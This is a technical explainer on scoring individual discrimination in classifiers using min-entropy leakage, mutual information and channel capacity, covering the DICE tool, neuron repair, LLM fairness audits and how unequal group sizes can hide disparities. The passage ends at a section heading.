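Group acceptance rates cannot reveal individual discrimination, but anyone who can run a classifier can test for it by entering the same person several times and changing only the protected attributes. DICE, the testing tool that Monjezi and colleagues built for neural networks, does this and scores each case in bits. Like any test of individual discrimination, it misses bias that enters through other features, such as engine power in the car insurance example.

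### From network scores to bits

Suppose the protected attributes are sex with two values, race with two values and age with four bands, which makes m = 16 combinations. DICE holds a person's other features fixed and runs the network once for each combination. Each run gives a score between 0 and 1, such as the predicted probability that the person will repay a loan. DICE then sorts the 16 scores into k classes, so that no two scores in the same class differ by more than a tolerance of 0.025. If k = 1, the protected attributes make no noticeable difference for this person.

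The classes define a channel with one row for each combination and one column for each class. A trained network always gives the same score for the same input, so each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Monjezi and colleagues assume a uniform prior, so each combination has probability 1/m.

These two assumptions reduce min-entropy leakage to a count. The observer knows the network and the person's other features, learns which class the score falls in, and guesses the combination. Before learning the class, the observer is right with probability 1/m. Afterwards, the best the observer can do is name one member of the class, which is right for that combination and wrong for the others in the class. There is therefore one correct guess per class:

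V(G) = 1/m and V(G|D) = k/m, so min-entropy leakage = log2( (k/m) / (1/m) ) = log2(k).

Teuber and Beckert define the same chance of success for a whole program, where the observer also sees the unprotected inputs. DICE calculates it for one setting of those inputs at a time.

Mutual information also becomes simpler. As with Smith's two programs, it equals the entropy of the output, which here is the class. If class i contains n_i combinations,

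I(G;D) = log2(m) − sum over i of (n_i/m) log2(n_i).

This equals log2(k) when all k classes are the same size and is smaller otherwise. Mutual information therefore depends on class sizes, while min-entropy leakage depends only on the number of classes.

### Two applicants whom the measures rank in opposite orders

Monjezi and colleagues illustrate the difference with four people and 16 protected combinations:

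| Class sizes | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4/16 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.32 bits | 1.875 bits | 5/16 |
| 16 classes of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16/16 |

A yes-or-no test for discrimination separates only the person with one class from the other three. Both measures in bits also give the person with 16 classes the highest severity score, but they differ on the two in between.

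The four-class applicant's score depends only on age, with one class for each age band. The five-class applicant's score depends on race, sex and age. For one of the two races, the score is the same whatever the applicant's sex and age. For the other race, one sex forms a single class and the other divides into three classes by age.

Min-entropy leakage ranks the five-class applicant as worse because the fifth class gives the observer one more correct guess. Mutual information ranks the four-class applicant as worse because the largest of the five classes still leaves the observer with eight possible combinations. On average, an observer needs another 2 yes-or-no questions to identify the four-class applicant's combination and 2.125 to identify the five-class applicant's.

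For a deterministic network, the two measures always rank cases the same way when there are only two protected values, but they can rank cases differently when there are 16. Five classes have between 1.31 bits of mutual information, when their sizes are 12, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 2.31 bits, when their sizes are as equal as possible. Three classes can have up to 1.58 bits. A five-class case therefore always outranks a two-class case on both measures, but it may rank below a three-class case on mutual information.

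### Searching for the worst cases

DICE scores both the people in a dataset and new cases, which it creates by changing the unprotected features of real records to produce more classes. At each step, it takes two protected combinations from the largest class and computes the gradient of the network's error for each, which shows how small changes in the features would affect that error. It then shifts features for which the two gradients point in the same direction, to try to split the class.

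Whenever a step increases the number of classes or the distance between them, a second phase begins. An optimizer searches similar cases for ones that move the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes further apart. This phase generates large numbers of discriminatory cases.

Monjezi and colleagues trained networks with the same six-layer design on ten datasets and searched each network for an hour. The table gives averages over ten runs, with each network's rank in brackets. MEPS15 and MEPS16 come from an American survey of medical spending.

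| Dataset | What the network predicts | Protected combinations | Most classes found | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | High income | 90 | 35.6 | 4.05 (1) | 2.64 (1) |
| MEPS15 | Use of health benefits | 36 | 18.5 | 2.61 (2) | 1.62 (5) |
| Heart | Heart disease | 14 | 10.0 | 2.31 (3) | 1.80 (3) |
| Bank Marketing | Subscribing to a service | 9 | 8.9 | 2.25 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
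| MEPS16 | Use of health benefits | 36 | 19.3 | 2.21 (5) | 1.52 (6) |
| Default | Credit default | 12 | 11.3 | 2.10 (6) | 1.78 (4) |
| Students | Passing a course | 16 | 10.9 | 1.93 (7) | 1.35 (8) |
| Compas | Reoffending | 12 | 10.2 | 1.81 (8) | 1.40 (7) |
| German Credit | Good credit | 16 | 9.6 | 1.61 (9) | 1.10 (10) |
| Diabetes | Diabetes | 9 or 10 | 7.9 | 1.40 (10) | 1.11 (9) |

On average, the search increased the number of classes to 3.4 times the number in the original samples. The largest increase was in the Students network, from 1.9 to 10.9.

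The scores in bits appear to be averages over the generated cases. A tolerance of 0.025 allows at most 40 classes, so the maximum score for Adult Census is log2(40), or 5.3 bits. Monjezi and colleagues describe its score of 4.05 bits as 76% of the protected information, and say that DICE found cases using "up to" this share. However, a case with 35.6 classes would score 5.15 bits, or 97% of the maximum, so the worst cases use considerably more than 76%.

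The two measures rank the ten networks similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders. The largest changes are for MEPS15, which falls from second by min-entropy leakage to fifth by mutual information, and for Bank Marketing, which rises from fourth to second. This may be partly because MEPS15 has 36 protected combinations and Bank Marketing has 9, so MEPS15 can have more classes. Dividing each network's min-entropy leakage by its own maximum also puts Bank Marketing second and MEPS15 roughly fifth.

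That adjustment does not change the order of cases within one network, because the maximum is the same for every case. A developer needs this order to decide what to fix first, but the published averages do not show how often the measures disagree about it. The only counts by severity use the number of classes as the measure. In the Adult Census network, an average of 6 cases out of 230,593 reached the highest number of classes, about 29 reached the second highest and about 112 the third.

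Seven of the ten networks had fewer than 50 cases at the top level, few enough for a developer to review. The Bank Marketing network had 5,118.5 on average, out of 172,686. Mutual information wouldn't break most of the ties among these cases, because with nine protected combinations and nine classes, every class has one member, so all such cases also have the same mutual information.

### Comparison with earlier tools

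Earlier fairness-testing tools classify each case as either discriminatory or not and search for as many discriminatory cases as possible. Monjezi and colleagues compared DICE with three of these tools, AEQUITAS, ADF and NeuronFair, in 15-minute runs on one protected attribute at a time. With sex as the protected attribute in the Adult Census network, DICE generated about 79,000 discriminatory cases, compared with 10,400 for AEQUITAS, 18,200 for ADF and 21,600 for NeuronFair. Across all the tests, DICE found 2.3 to 27.1 times as many as any rival.

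DICE took an average of 1.46 seconds to find its first case, compared with 0.03 for AEQUITAS. But it reached a thousand cases in an average of 57 seconds, while the other three took between 135 and 198. In the phase that generates most cases, 78% of the inputs DICE tried were discriminatory, compared with 21% to 33% for the others.

Monjezi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a graded search objective, which measures partial progress, whereas a yes-or-no test shows no change until a decision flips. The results support that explanation, but they aren't evidence for favoring min-entropy leakage over mutual information. The second phase maximizes the distance between classes, which neither measure includes, and the researchers did not test a version guided by mutual information.

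The number of cases found is also a poor guide to how biased a model is. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents BoxQTE, a tool that maps every region of discriminatory inputs in a model made of many decision trees, then draws examples from those regions. One credit model had an almost perfect fairness measure of 0.9996, yet BoxQTE produced 999,987 discriminatory cases from it in 32 seconds. The best of the older tools found at most 1,930 in an hour.

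*MAFT* (2024) describes a search method that estimates gradients from a network's outputs alone, so a tester doesn't need access to its internals. It found about as many cases as ADF, which does need that access. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) argues that gradient searches such as ADF can stall where the gradient vanishes or get stuck at a local optimum. It presents PyFair, a tool that uses constraint solvers to explore a network's decision paths systematically.

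### Repairing individual neurons

DICE also looks for the parts of a network that cause the dependence. It first finds the layer where sensitivity to protected attributes increases most sharply, which was the second layer in seven of the ten networks. It then forces each neuron in that layer to be active or inactive and records how the number of classes changes. It considers only interventions that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original.

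The most successful repair forced one neuron in the Students network to stay active. It reduced the average number of classes from 6.42 to 2.29 (64%) and lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. In the Default network, the best repair of this kind reduced the number of classes by only about 5%. Switching a neuron off reduced the number by 6% to 27% in the seven networks where DICE found a suitable neuron.

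These percentages are reductions in the number of classes, and the reductions in bits are smaller. In the Adult Census network, switching off one neuron reduced the average number of classes from 22.7 to 18.2. Monjezi and colleagues report this as a 20% reduction in discrimination, but log2(k) falls by only 7%, from about 4.5 bits to 4.2.

Repairing one neuron at a time does not account for how neurons interact. *Debugging Machine Learning for Fairness* (Tan, 2023), lecture slides by one of DICE's creators, describes a follow-up method that switches off a set of neurons together. It tries different sets at random, gradually favours those that make the network fairer, and penalizes any set that makes predictions much worse. *Attention Pruning* (2025) applies the same kind of search to large language models, removing attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another.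 In tests on race, nationality, sexual orientation and age, fairness improved by up to 65%.

### What the number of classes leaves out

One of the two reasons Monjezi and colleagues give for ranking cases by min-entropy leakage is that it's never smaller than mutual information. But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and doubling every mutual information score would make the scores larger without changing their order.

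The other reason is their example. They describe the five-class applicant's discrimination as "more subtle, complex, and significant" than the four-class applicant's. The rule behind it is more complex, but they do not explain why that makes it more significant. A simple count gives the opposite result. If two different protected combinations are chosen at random, the four-class applicant's scores fall into different classes 80% of the time, and the five-class applicant's do so 71% of the time.

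The count of classes is least informative when a network gives only a yes-or-no label, because there can then be only one or two classes, and min-entropy leakage is either 0 or 1 bit. Suppose a network accepts one applicant under 15 of the 16 protected combinations and rejects them under the other, while it accepts a second applicant under eight combinations and rejects them under eight. Min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in both cases, because the observer's chance of a correct guess is 2/16 in each, but mutual information is 0.34 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

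Whether that distinction is an advantage depends on what a developer wants to find. A network that rejects an applicant under only one combination may be singling out a small group, such as older women of one race. Mutual information gives this case a low score because the other 15 combinations receive the same decision. A developer particularly concerned about small groups could reasonably prefer min-entropy leakage, which does not lower the score for that reason.

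Neither measure accounts for how far apart the classes' scores are. One applicant might score 0.60, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69 or 0.72, depending on the protected combination. These five classes give 2.32 bits of min-entropy leakage, although the applicant is always accepted if the cut-off is 0.5. Another applicant might score 0.05 under half of the combinations and 0.95 under the rest. These two classes give only 1 bit, although the protected attributes decide the outcome. Mutual information ranks the two applicants in the same order if the five classes are of similar size.

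DICE's search objective uses distance only to break ties. It adds a distance bonus of less than 1 to the number of classes, so one extra class always counts for more than any distance.

A very large number of classes guarantees a wide range of scores. If the classes are bands of width 0.025, scores in 36 different bands must span more than 0.85 of the scale. The guarantee is much weaker for networks with few protected combinations. Scores in nine classes, the most possible for Bank Marketing, could span less than 0.2.

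The tolerance also affects the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.025, the applicant with scores from 0.60 to 0.72 would have three classes rather than five, and min-entropy leakage would fall to 1.58 bits. The applicant with scores of 0.05 and 0.95 would still have two classes.

Mutual information has a further weakness here, because class sizes can depend on where the boundaries fall. Suppose one combination scores 0.50, eight score 0.52 and seven score 0.54. Two classes are enough, but the scores of 0.52 could belong with either neighbour. Grouping them with 0.50 gives classes of 9 and 7 and mutual information of 0.99 bits, while grouping them with 0.54 gives classes of 1 and 15 and mutual information of 0.34 bits. Min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in both cases.

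Some of the cases may also describe people who could not exist. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that changing protected attributes can produce unrealistic combinations and so exaggerate discrimination, although they apply some common-sense limits, such as a valid range of ages. They did not compare either ranking with the harm the cases would cause, or with developers' views about which to fix first. The study therefore shows that the two measures can order cases differently, but not which order is better.

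### Later measures of severity for classifiers

Three later papers by members of the same research group measure severity in different ways. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses the number of classes directly, with a tolerance of 0.05. Its tool, HyFair, uses a solver to prove that a network doesn't discriminate or to find a first example of discrimination. If it finds one, it then searches for cases with more classes. In one income-prediction network, HyFair generated about 2,245 discriminatory cases, about four of which reached the maximum of 19 classes.

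Akash and colleagues also found that repairs can reduce the number of discriminatory cases while making the worst case worse. They retrained 18 networks on the cases HyFair had found. In one Bank Marketing network, the number of discriminatory cases fell from 1,608 to 264, but the maximum number of classes rose from six to nine. Rules that stop a network from deciding in regions where it is especially erratic were more reliable. These rules gave the largest reduction in the maximum number of classes in 67% of the networks, though people in those regions would still need a decision from somewhere else.

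Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, calculate how much each person's score changes when one protected attribute is switched to its other value, which counting classes does not measure. A positive change means that the person would have done better as a member of the other group. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums such as record temperatures, to estimate the largest changes to expect in each group.

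In tests of four types of model on ten tasks, a difference of more than 0.05 between groups counted as discrimination. Average changes revealed discrimination in 10 of the 40 models, while extreme changes revealed it in 19. In an income-prediction network, the average changes for black and white people differed by 0.07. The expected extreme changes were 0.28 for black people and 0.15 for white people, a difference of 0.13.

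Methods that improve average fairness can make these extremes worse, and four common ones did so in 35% of cases. For the income network, one such method reduced the average gap in error rates between races from 0.05 to 0.02, but the expected extreme change rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for white people and from 0.28 to 0.77 for black people.

The new measure, the difference between the two groups' extremes, can shrink while individual cases get worse. In this example it fell from 0.13 to 0.07 in size, even though the scores of the worst-affected people in both groups came to depend far more on race. A developer looking for severe individual cases would need each group's extreme as well as the difference. Monjezi and colleagues also note that nobody knows the true worst case. The largest change in a validation dataset gives only a lower bound.

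Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's code-editor extension again scores people in bits, but its Shannon score also reflects the model's ordinary uncertainty. It flags anyone who scores above 0.1 bits as a case of discrimination. Under the published formula, that includes everyone whose average predicted probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%, even if protected attributes have no effect. This may explain why the tool flagged all 200 people tested in the German Credit data, although only 3.5% of them failed its four-fifths test.

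### Measuring severity in language models

DICE's shortcut does not directly apply to large language models, which write text and may answer the same question differently each time. A row of the channel can then spread its probability over several answers, so min-entropy leakage is no longer simply log2(k), and a tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. Recent tests of language models have mostly measured severity in other ways.

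Some researchers count failures. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a protected attribute and records a failure when the two answers are not similar enough. With the paper's preferred similarity measure and a threshold of 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed on 8,149 of 10,858 pairs (75%), and a Llama 2 model failed on 92%. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, and a failure caused by a slight change of wording counts the same as one caused by a reversed recommendation.

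They may also include differences that have nothing to do with the protected attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured how much answers change after harmless edits to a prompt and used this as a baseline. It repeated an earlier study that had found racial disparities in language models' recommendations for treating pain. Four of the five statistically significant demographic effects had a matching effect from harmless edits. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness in generative models, recommends paired prompts with controlled random seeds so that chance variation does not look like a group effect. DICE needs no baseline for random variation because its networks are deterministic and it changes only the protected entries in a table.

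The closest equivalent to DICE's scores for individual cases is in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model the same scenarios with and without potentially biasing information. They treated the decision made without that information as the fair one and measured the size and direction of any departure from it.

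Other tests measure how far an answer moves along a scale. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked 11 models to assign priorities to emergency calls and measured severity as the shift in priority. It used 15 pairs of scenarios that differed in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Six pairs, all describing violence in progress, produced almost no shift in any model. All of the substantial bias came from the other nine, which had no clear signs of a threat. Severity therefore depended strongly on how much other information the model had.

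Another approach considers only the worst results. *SHARP* (2026) ranks models by their average harm score over the worst 5% of 901 prompts, where harm covers bias along with other ethical and factual problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69, DeepSeek-Chat 5.73 and Mistral-Large 5.99, although models with such different worst cases can look similar on average. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether the shape of the distribution of extreme results also helps to distinguish language models. On one toxicity benchmark, the shape added nothing to what the bulk of the data already showed. This is a reason to be cautious about using extreme value theory to predict how bad a model's rarest outputs will be, but testers can still compare the worst results they have observed.

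The direction of a bias can matter as much as its size. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with either vague descriptions of students or concrete measures of their performance. Concrete information reduced the average size of the bias from 0.19 to 0.07. On one question, about whether a student lacked effort, it also reversed the direction. Compared with a control group, models judged immigrant students more harshly by 0.25 when the descriptions were vague and positive, and more sympathetically by 0.30 when given neutral performance data. Min-entropy leakage and mutual information would not show this reversal, because they measure how much an answer reveals about a student's group, not which group it favours.

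## When unequal group sizes hide a defect

DICE treats every combination of protected attributes as equally common. An auditor who works from group acceptance rates might instead use each group's actual share of applicants as the prior. Min-entropy leakage can then be exactly zero even when a classifier treats the groups very differently.

### A 60-point gap with zero leakage

Call the hiring classifier from the running example defect A. It accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. Defect B is a classifier that approves 90% of a majority group and 30% of a minority group, and the majority makes up 90% of the applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, the outcomes of defect B are on average these:

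| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Minority | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Both groups | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Before seeing a decision, the observer guesses "majority" and is right 900 times. "Majority" is still the best guess for both the approved applicants and the rejected ones, though only by 90 to 70 among the rejected. The observer is therefore still right 810 + 90 = 900 times after seeing the decisions, so min-entropy leakage is log2(0.9/0.9) = 0.

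| | Defect A | Defect B |
|---|---|---|
| Group shares | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
| Approval rates | 50% and 40% | 90% and 30% |
| Parity gap | 10 points | 60 points |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.138 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.007 bits | 0.124 bits |

Mutual information is about 17 times as high for defect B as for defect A, and B is also worse by the parity gap and the four-fifths rule. B affects more people too, since approving the disadvantaged group at the other group's rate would help 60 more people under defect B, compared with 50 under defect A. Either ranking was defensible when the running example's employer was compared with the selective one, but here it is hard to find a fairness reason for ranking A above B. Yet a developer who sorted defects by min-entropy leakage would put B at the bottom of the list, level with classifiers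 that have no defect.

### The condition for zero leakage

Let m be the largest group. Posterior vulnerability adds up the largest entry in each column of the joint distribution. Each of these is at least as large as m's entry in the same column, P(m)P(d|m). Since m's row of the channel sums to one, m's entries add up to P(m), which is the vulnerability before the decision. Therefore

V(G|D) ≥ P(m) = V(G),

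and the two sides are equal exactly when m has the largest entry in every column. Min-entropy leakage is zero if and only if, for every decision d and every other group g,

P(m)P(d|m) ≥ P(g)P(d|g).

For min-entropy leakage to be zero, the largest group must remain the best guess after every decision. This always holds when every group has the same row in the channel, but it can also hold when the rows differ. That is why the lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) state that equal rows imply zero leakage "but not viceversa".

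Soares and colleagues illustrate the condition with a thought experiment. Two attackers, Bob and Alice, have the same aim, but only Alice has seen the system's output. Bob tells Alice what he would do, and the leak is how much better Alice expects to do by following her own best strategy instead of his. Under defect B, Alice learns that a rejected applicant has a 44% chance of belonging to the minority, up from 10%. But that is still less than half, so she makes the same guess as Bob and gains nothing.

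Dividing both sides of the condition by P(g)P(d|m) shows how large a difference in treatment can remain hidden:

P(d|g) / P(d|m) ≤ P(m) / P(g).

With a 90% majority, the right-hand side is 9, so a decision changes the observer's guess only if minority applicants receive it more than nine times as often as majority applicants do. Under defect B, the classifier rejects minority applicants seven times as often, so the leakage is zero. It would stay at zero until the minority's approval rate fell below 10%, and even if the classifier rejected every minority applicant, the leakage would be only 0.016 bits.

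By the same condition, the hiring rates of 50% and 40% produce leakage only when group A makes up between 44.4% and 54.5% of the applicants. Outside that range, min-entropy leakage is zero even though the ten-point gap remains.

Unequal group sizes can hide a defect even when no group is a majority. Suppose two groups each make up 45% of applicants and a third makes up 10%. If a classifier approves half of each large group and nobody from the small one, rejected members of the small group are 10% of all applicants, while those of each large group are 22.5%. Min-entropy leakage is zero despite a parity gap of 50 percentage points. Groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as older women of one race, are a particular concern because many of them are small.

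The condition is also easy to meet. If a two-by-two joint distribution is chosen at random, with all such tables equally likely, either group is equally likely to have the larger entry in each column. The same group therefore has the larger entry in both columns half of the time, so half of all such tables have zero min-entropy leakage, though almost none of them have equal treatment. Nogueira generated about 3 million tables covering the possibilities on a fine grid. In around a third of them, leakage was minimal in both directions, meaning that neither the group nor the decision helped with guessing the other. Zero leakage is therefore not a rare coincidence among possible tables, although real classifiers are not random tables.

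Other ways of scoring a single guess have the same problem. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) also measures leakage by subtracting the prior vulnerability from the posterior one. For a given prior, subtraction ranks channels in the same order as division, and it also gives zero when the best guess never changes. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) compares the observer's error rates instead of success rates. For defect B, the error rate is 10% both with and without the decision, so the ratio is 1, the value for a perfectly secure system.

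### How fast mutual information shrinks

Mutual information stays above zero as long as both groups have some members and their approval rates differ, but it also becomes smaller as the minority does. The table keeps defect B's approval rates of 90% and 30% and changes only the minority's share:

| Minority's share | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.678 bits | 0.296 bits |
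| 20% | 0.104 bits | 0.209 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.124 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.015 bits |

With these rates, min-entropy leakage reaches zero when the minority's share falls to 12.5%. Mutual information never reaches zero, but for a small minority it falls roughly in proportion to the minority's share. The reason is that mutual information is an average, weighted by group size, of how far each group's decision rates are from the overall rates. When the minority is small, the overall rates are almost the same as the majority's. The majority then contributes very little, and if q is the minority's share,

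I(G;D) ≈ q × sum over d of P(d|minority) log2( P(d|minority) / P(d|majority) ).

The sum is the relative entropy between the two groups' decision rates, and it doesn't depend on group size. For defect B's rates it is 1.49 bits, so the approximation gives 0.0149 bits for a 1% minority. The exact value is 0.0146 bits. The approximation only works if the majority sometimes receives each decision that the minority receives, because otherwise the sum is infinite.

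Group sizes can therefore change the order of defects under mutual information too. A classifier that approves 50% of one group and 35% of an equally large one has a mutual information of 0.0167 bits, slightly more than the classifier with a 60-point gap that disadvantages a 1% minority. The 60-point gap is far worse for each member of that minority than the 15-point gap is for each member of the group it disadvantages. One could still defend the order by counting people, because raising the lower approval rate to match the higher one would help 75 applicants in 1,000 in the first case and 6 in the second.

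Dividing mutual information by the entropy of the attribute, H(G), makes the score decline more slowly as the minority shrinks. For defect B's rates, the normalized score is 0.30 with equal groups, 0.26 with a 10% minority and 0.18 with a 1% minority.

### Should a fairness score depend on group shares?

Teuber and Beckert require a fairness metric to take its best value when the program satisfies demographic parity, and to give a less fair program a worse score. They show that one-guess success fails the second requirement when group sizes are very unequal.

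In their example, the majority makes up 98% of the population. Suppose a program approves 960 of 980 majority applicants and rejects all 20 minority applicants. Every approved applicant then belongs to the majority, and the 40 rejected applicants are split evenly between the groups. An observer's best strategy is to always guess "majority", which is right 980 times in 1,000. If the program treated the minority like the majority, one-guess success would still be 98%. Mutual information does distinguish the two programs. It is zero for equal treatment and 0.10 bits when the program rejects the whole minority, which is most of the 0.14 bits of entropy in the attribute.

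Teuber and Beckert also give a general rule for when the program's treatment of the minority cannot affect one-guess success. If μ is the majority's share of the population, this happens whenever the majority receives each decision with a probability of at least (1 − μ)/μ. For a 90% majority, the rule applies to any majority approval rate between 11.1% and 88.9%. Within that range, the score is the same whether the program approves every minority applicant or none. For yes-or-no decisions, the rule can apply only when the majority makes up at least two-thirds of the population. With a smaller majority, at least one of the two extremes (approving every minority applicant or approving none) produces some leakage, but the other can still be hidden, as can milder differences.

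Teuber and Beckert trace the problem to the measure's origins in security. One-guess success depends both on how much the program reveals and on how easy the attribute was to guess beforehand. This is reasonable in security, because a real attacker will use any public information about how common each secret is. But the observer in fairness is imaginary, and Teuber and Beckert argue that a biased credit algorithm is unacceptable whether the group it discriminates against makes up 10% or 50% of the population. They therefore calculate the score as if all groups were equally large.

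Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a similar warning about privacy attacks on machine-learning models. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record was used to train a model, and only 10% of the candidate records were. An attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. The unequal shares make this useless attack look successful, while in defect B they make a large disparity look harmless. Min-entropy leakage corrects the first error because it divides by the observer's initial success rate, but it does not correct the second.

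Even if bias against a small group is just as unacceptable as bias against a large one, a developer might reasonably give priority to the defect that affects more people, and would then want the severity score to account for group sizes. Min-entropy leakage does this poorly, since it gives defect B a score of zero although B affects more people than A. Mutual information does it better, because for small minorities it is roughly proportional to the number of people in the disadvantaged group.

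### One classifier in two countries

Nogueira presents the dependence on group shares as an advantage, using the hiring classifier from the running example. The Brazilian embassy in the United States uses it to screen candidates in both countries, with non-black applicants as group A and black applicants as group B. Brazilian law requires the embassy to publish the results, so anyone can try to infer a candidate's race from them.

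Nogueira uses each country's population shares as the prior. Brazil's are 46% non-black and 54% black, so an observer who hasn't seen a candidate's result should guess "black". That remains the best guess if the candidate is rejected, but it changes to "non-black" if the candidate is selected. Seeing the result raises the probability of guessing correctly from 0.54 to 0.554, a ratio of 1.03, so min-entropy leakage is 0.037 bits. In the United States, the shares are 86% non-black and 14% black. The best guess is "non-black" whatever the result, so the ratio is 1.00 and leakage is zero.

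The parity gap is ten points in both countries, but mutual information falls by about half, from 0.0073 bits with the Brazilian shares to 0.0035 bits with the American ones. It is hard to see why moving an unfair classifier to another country would make it fair. The country does affect how much the published results expose candidates' race, because a reader who guesses each candidate's race once does better with the results than without them in Brazil, but not in the United States.

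### Nogueira's experiments

Nogueira also tested how closely guessing leakage follows the parity gap on four real datasets: Adult Census Income, German Credit, COMPAS (which concerns reoffending) and Communities and Crime (in which each record describes an American community). For each dataset, Nogueira trained four types of model (naive Bayes, logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting) 30 times each, training on a random half of the data and measuring on the other half. The protected attributes were sex, age and, where available, race. For Communities and Crime, the equivalents were the percentages of divorced women, people over 65 and white people.

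The score was the probability of guessing the group correctly in one try after seeing the decision, divided by the probability before seeing it. Its correlation with the parity gap was 0.93. The same ratio for guessing the decision from the group had a correlation of 0.91. Nogueira concludes that the ratio is a reasonable fairness metric.

That conclusion needs qualifying because, with two equally large groups, the parity gap determines one-guess success, so the correlation would be 1 by definition. The experiments therefore mostly show how much unequal group sizes disturb this relationship, and Nogueira limited this effect by splitting numerical attributes at the median, which makes the two groups nearly equal. The communities data also had much higher leakage than the other datasets. Large differences between datasets can produce a high correlation even if the two scores often rank models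 trained on the same data differently.

Some models had a large parity gap but no min-entropy leakage. Some of these cases may arise because about 86% of the people in the Adult data are white. With that share, a decision changes the best guess of a person's race only if non-white people receive it at more than about six times the rate of white people.

To investigate, Nogueira varied the definition of the protected group in the communities data. In the main experiments, a community belonged to this group if its percentage of white residents was below the median of 85%. Nogueira then tried 100 thresholds. Leakage peaked near the median, where the groups were about equally large, and was lowest when the threshold was far from it.

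Leakage disappeared because the group sizes changed. Moving the threshold also changes which communities are in each group, which could have changed how differently the models treated the groups. Nogueira plotted the capacity, which equals 1 plus the parity gap, for the same thresholds, and it stayed roughly constant, so the models were treating the groups about as unequally as before.

A further experiment varied the share of favourable outcomes in the data from 1% to 100% by removing records. Leakage about the group was highest when favourable and unfavourable outcomes were about equally common, and approached its minimum when one of them was rare. Leakage about the outcome fell to its minimum in several of these cases, because an observer who already knows that almost everyone is approved has little reason to guess otherwise for either group. Nogueira recommends using average leakage when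 both the groups and the outcomes are roughly balanced.

Imbalance also affects established fairness metrics. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) finds that some of the six metrics it analyzes are much more sensitive than others to how common each true outcome is. For example, equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who deserve approval, is more sensitive than a comparison of each group's overall accuracy.

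### When real shares are the right prior

Real group shares are the right prior when the concern is that a decision exposes someone's group. Teuber and Beckert accept that an attacker would use them, and Nogueira recommends average leakage for measuring what an observer learns in a specific population. Assuming equal groups would overstate the leakage of the embassy's classifier, giving 0.138 bits in both countries. With the real shares, the leakage is 0.037 bits in Brazil and zero in the United States.

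The auditor then has to get the shares right, and small errors can matter. The embassy's classifier has positive leakage only if non-black people make up between 44.4% and 54.5% of the candidates. The Brazilian share is 46%, and at 44% leakage would be zero. Nogueira's figures also describe each country's population, while the auditor needs the shares among candidates. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warn that an analysis will overestimate a system's security if the real prior allows more leakage than the assumed one. An observer who knows more about a candidate, such as their neighbourhood, also starts from a different prior.

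Even with the right shares, zero leakage guarantees safety only against an observer who gains by naming the most likely group. If defect B's decisions were public, anyone could work out that a rejected applicant has a 44% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with 10% for applicants in general. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring from that minority and would act on a 40% suspicion could use the list of rejections to do so.

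## Removing group sizes from the score

Min-entropy leakage can miss a 60-point gap because it depends on how common each group is. An auditor can remove group sizes from the score by calculating leakage with a uniform prior, as if all groups were equally large, or by calculating the channel's capacity, the largest leakage any prior can produce. Both methods use only the rates at which each group receives each decision, and for min-entropy leakage they give the same number.

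### The largest leakage a channel can have

Posterior vulnerability is the sum over decisions of the largest P(g)P(d|g). No group's share is bigger than that of the largest group, which is V(G). Replacing every P(g) with V(G) can therefore only increase the sum:

V(G|D) ≤ V(G) × sum over d of max over g of P(d|g).

Dividing both sides by V(G) gives an upper limit on the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability. To calculate this limit, an auditor takes the highest probability that any group has of each decision and adds these up. If all groups are equally large, every P(g) already equals V(G), so the ratio reaches the limit. Therefore

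capacity = log2( sum over d of max over g of P(d|g) ).

Alvim and colleagues apply the formula to a cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. Only one person in 125 has cancer, so "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, and min-entropy leakage is zero. The highest probability of a positive result is 0.90 and the highest probability of a negative result is 0.93. These add up to 1.83, so the capacity is 0.87 bits.

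Capacity also sets an upper bound on leakage for the real group shares. If a hiring classifier accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the highest acceptance rate and the highest rejection rate add up to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Seeing a decision can therefore multiply an observer's chance of guessing the group correctly by at most 1.1, whatever the mix of applicants.

### Yes-or-no decisions

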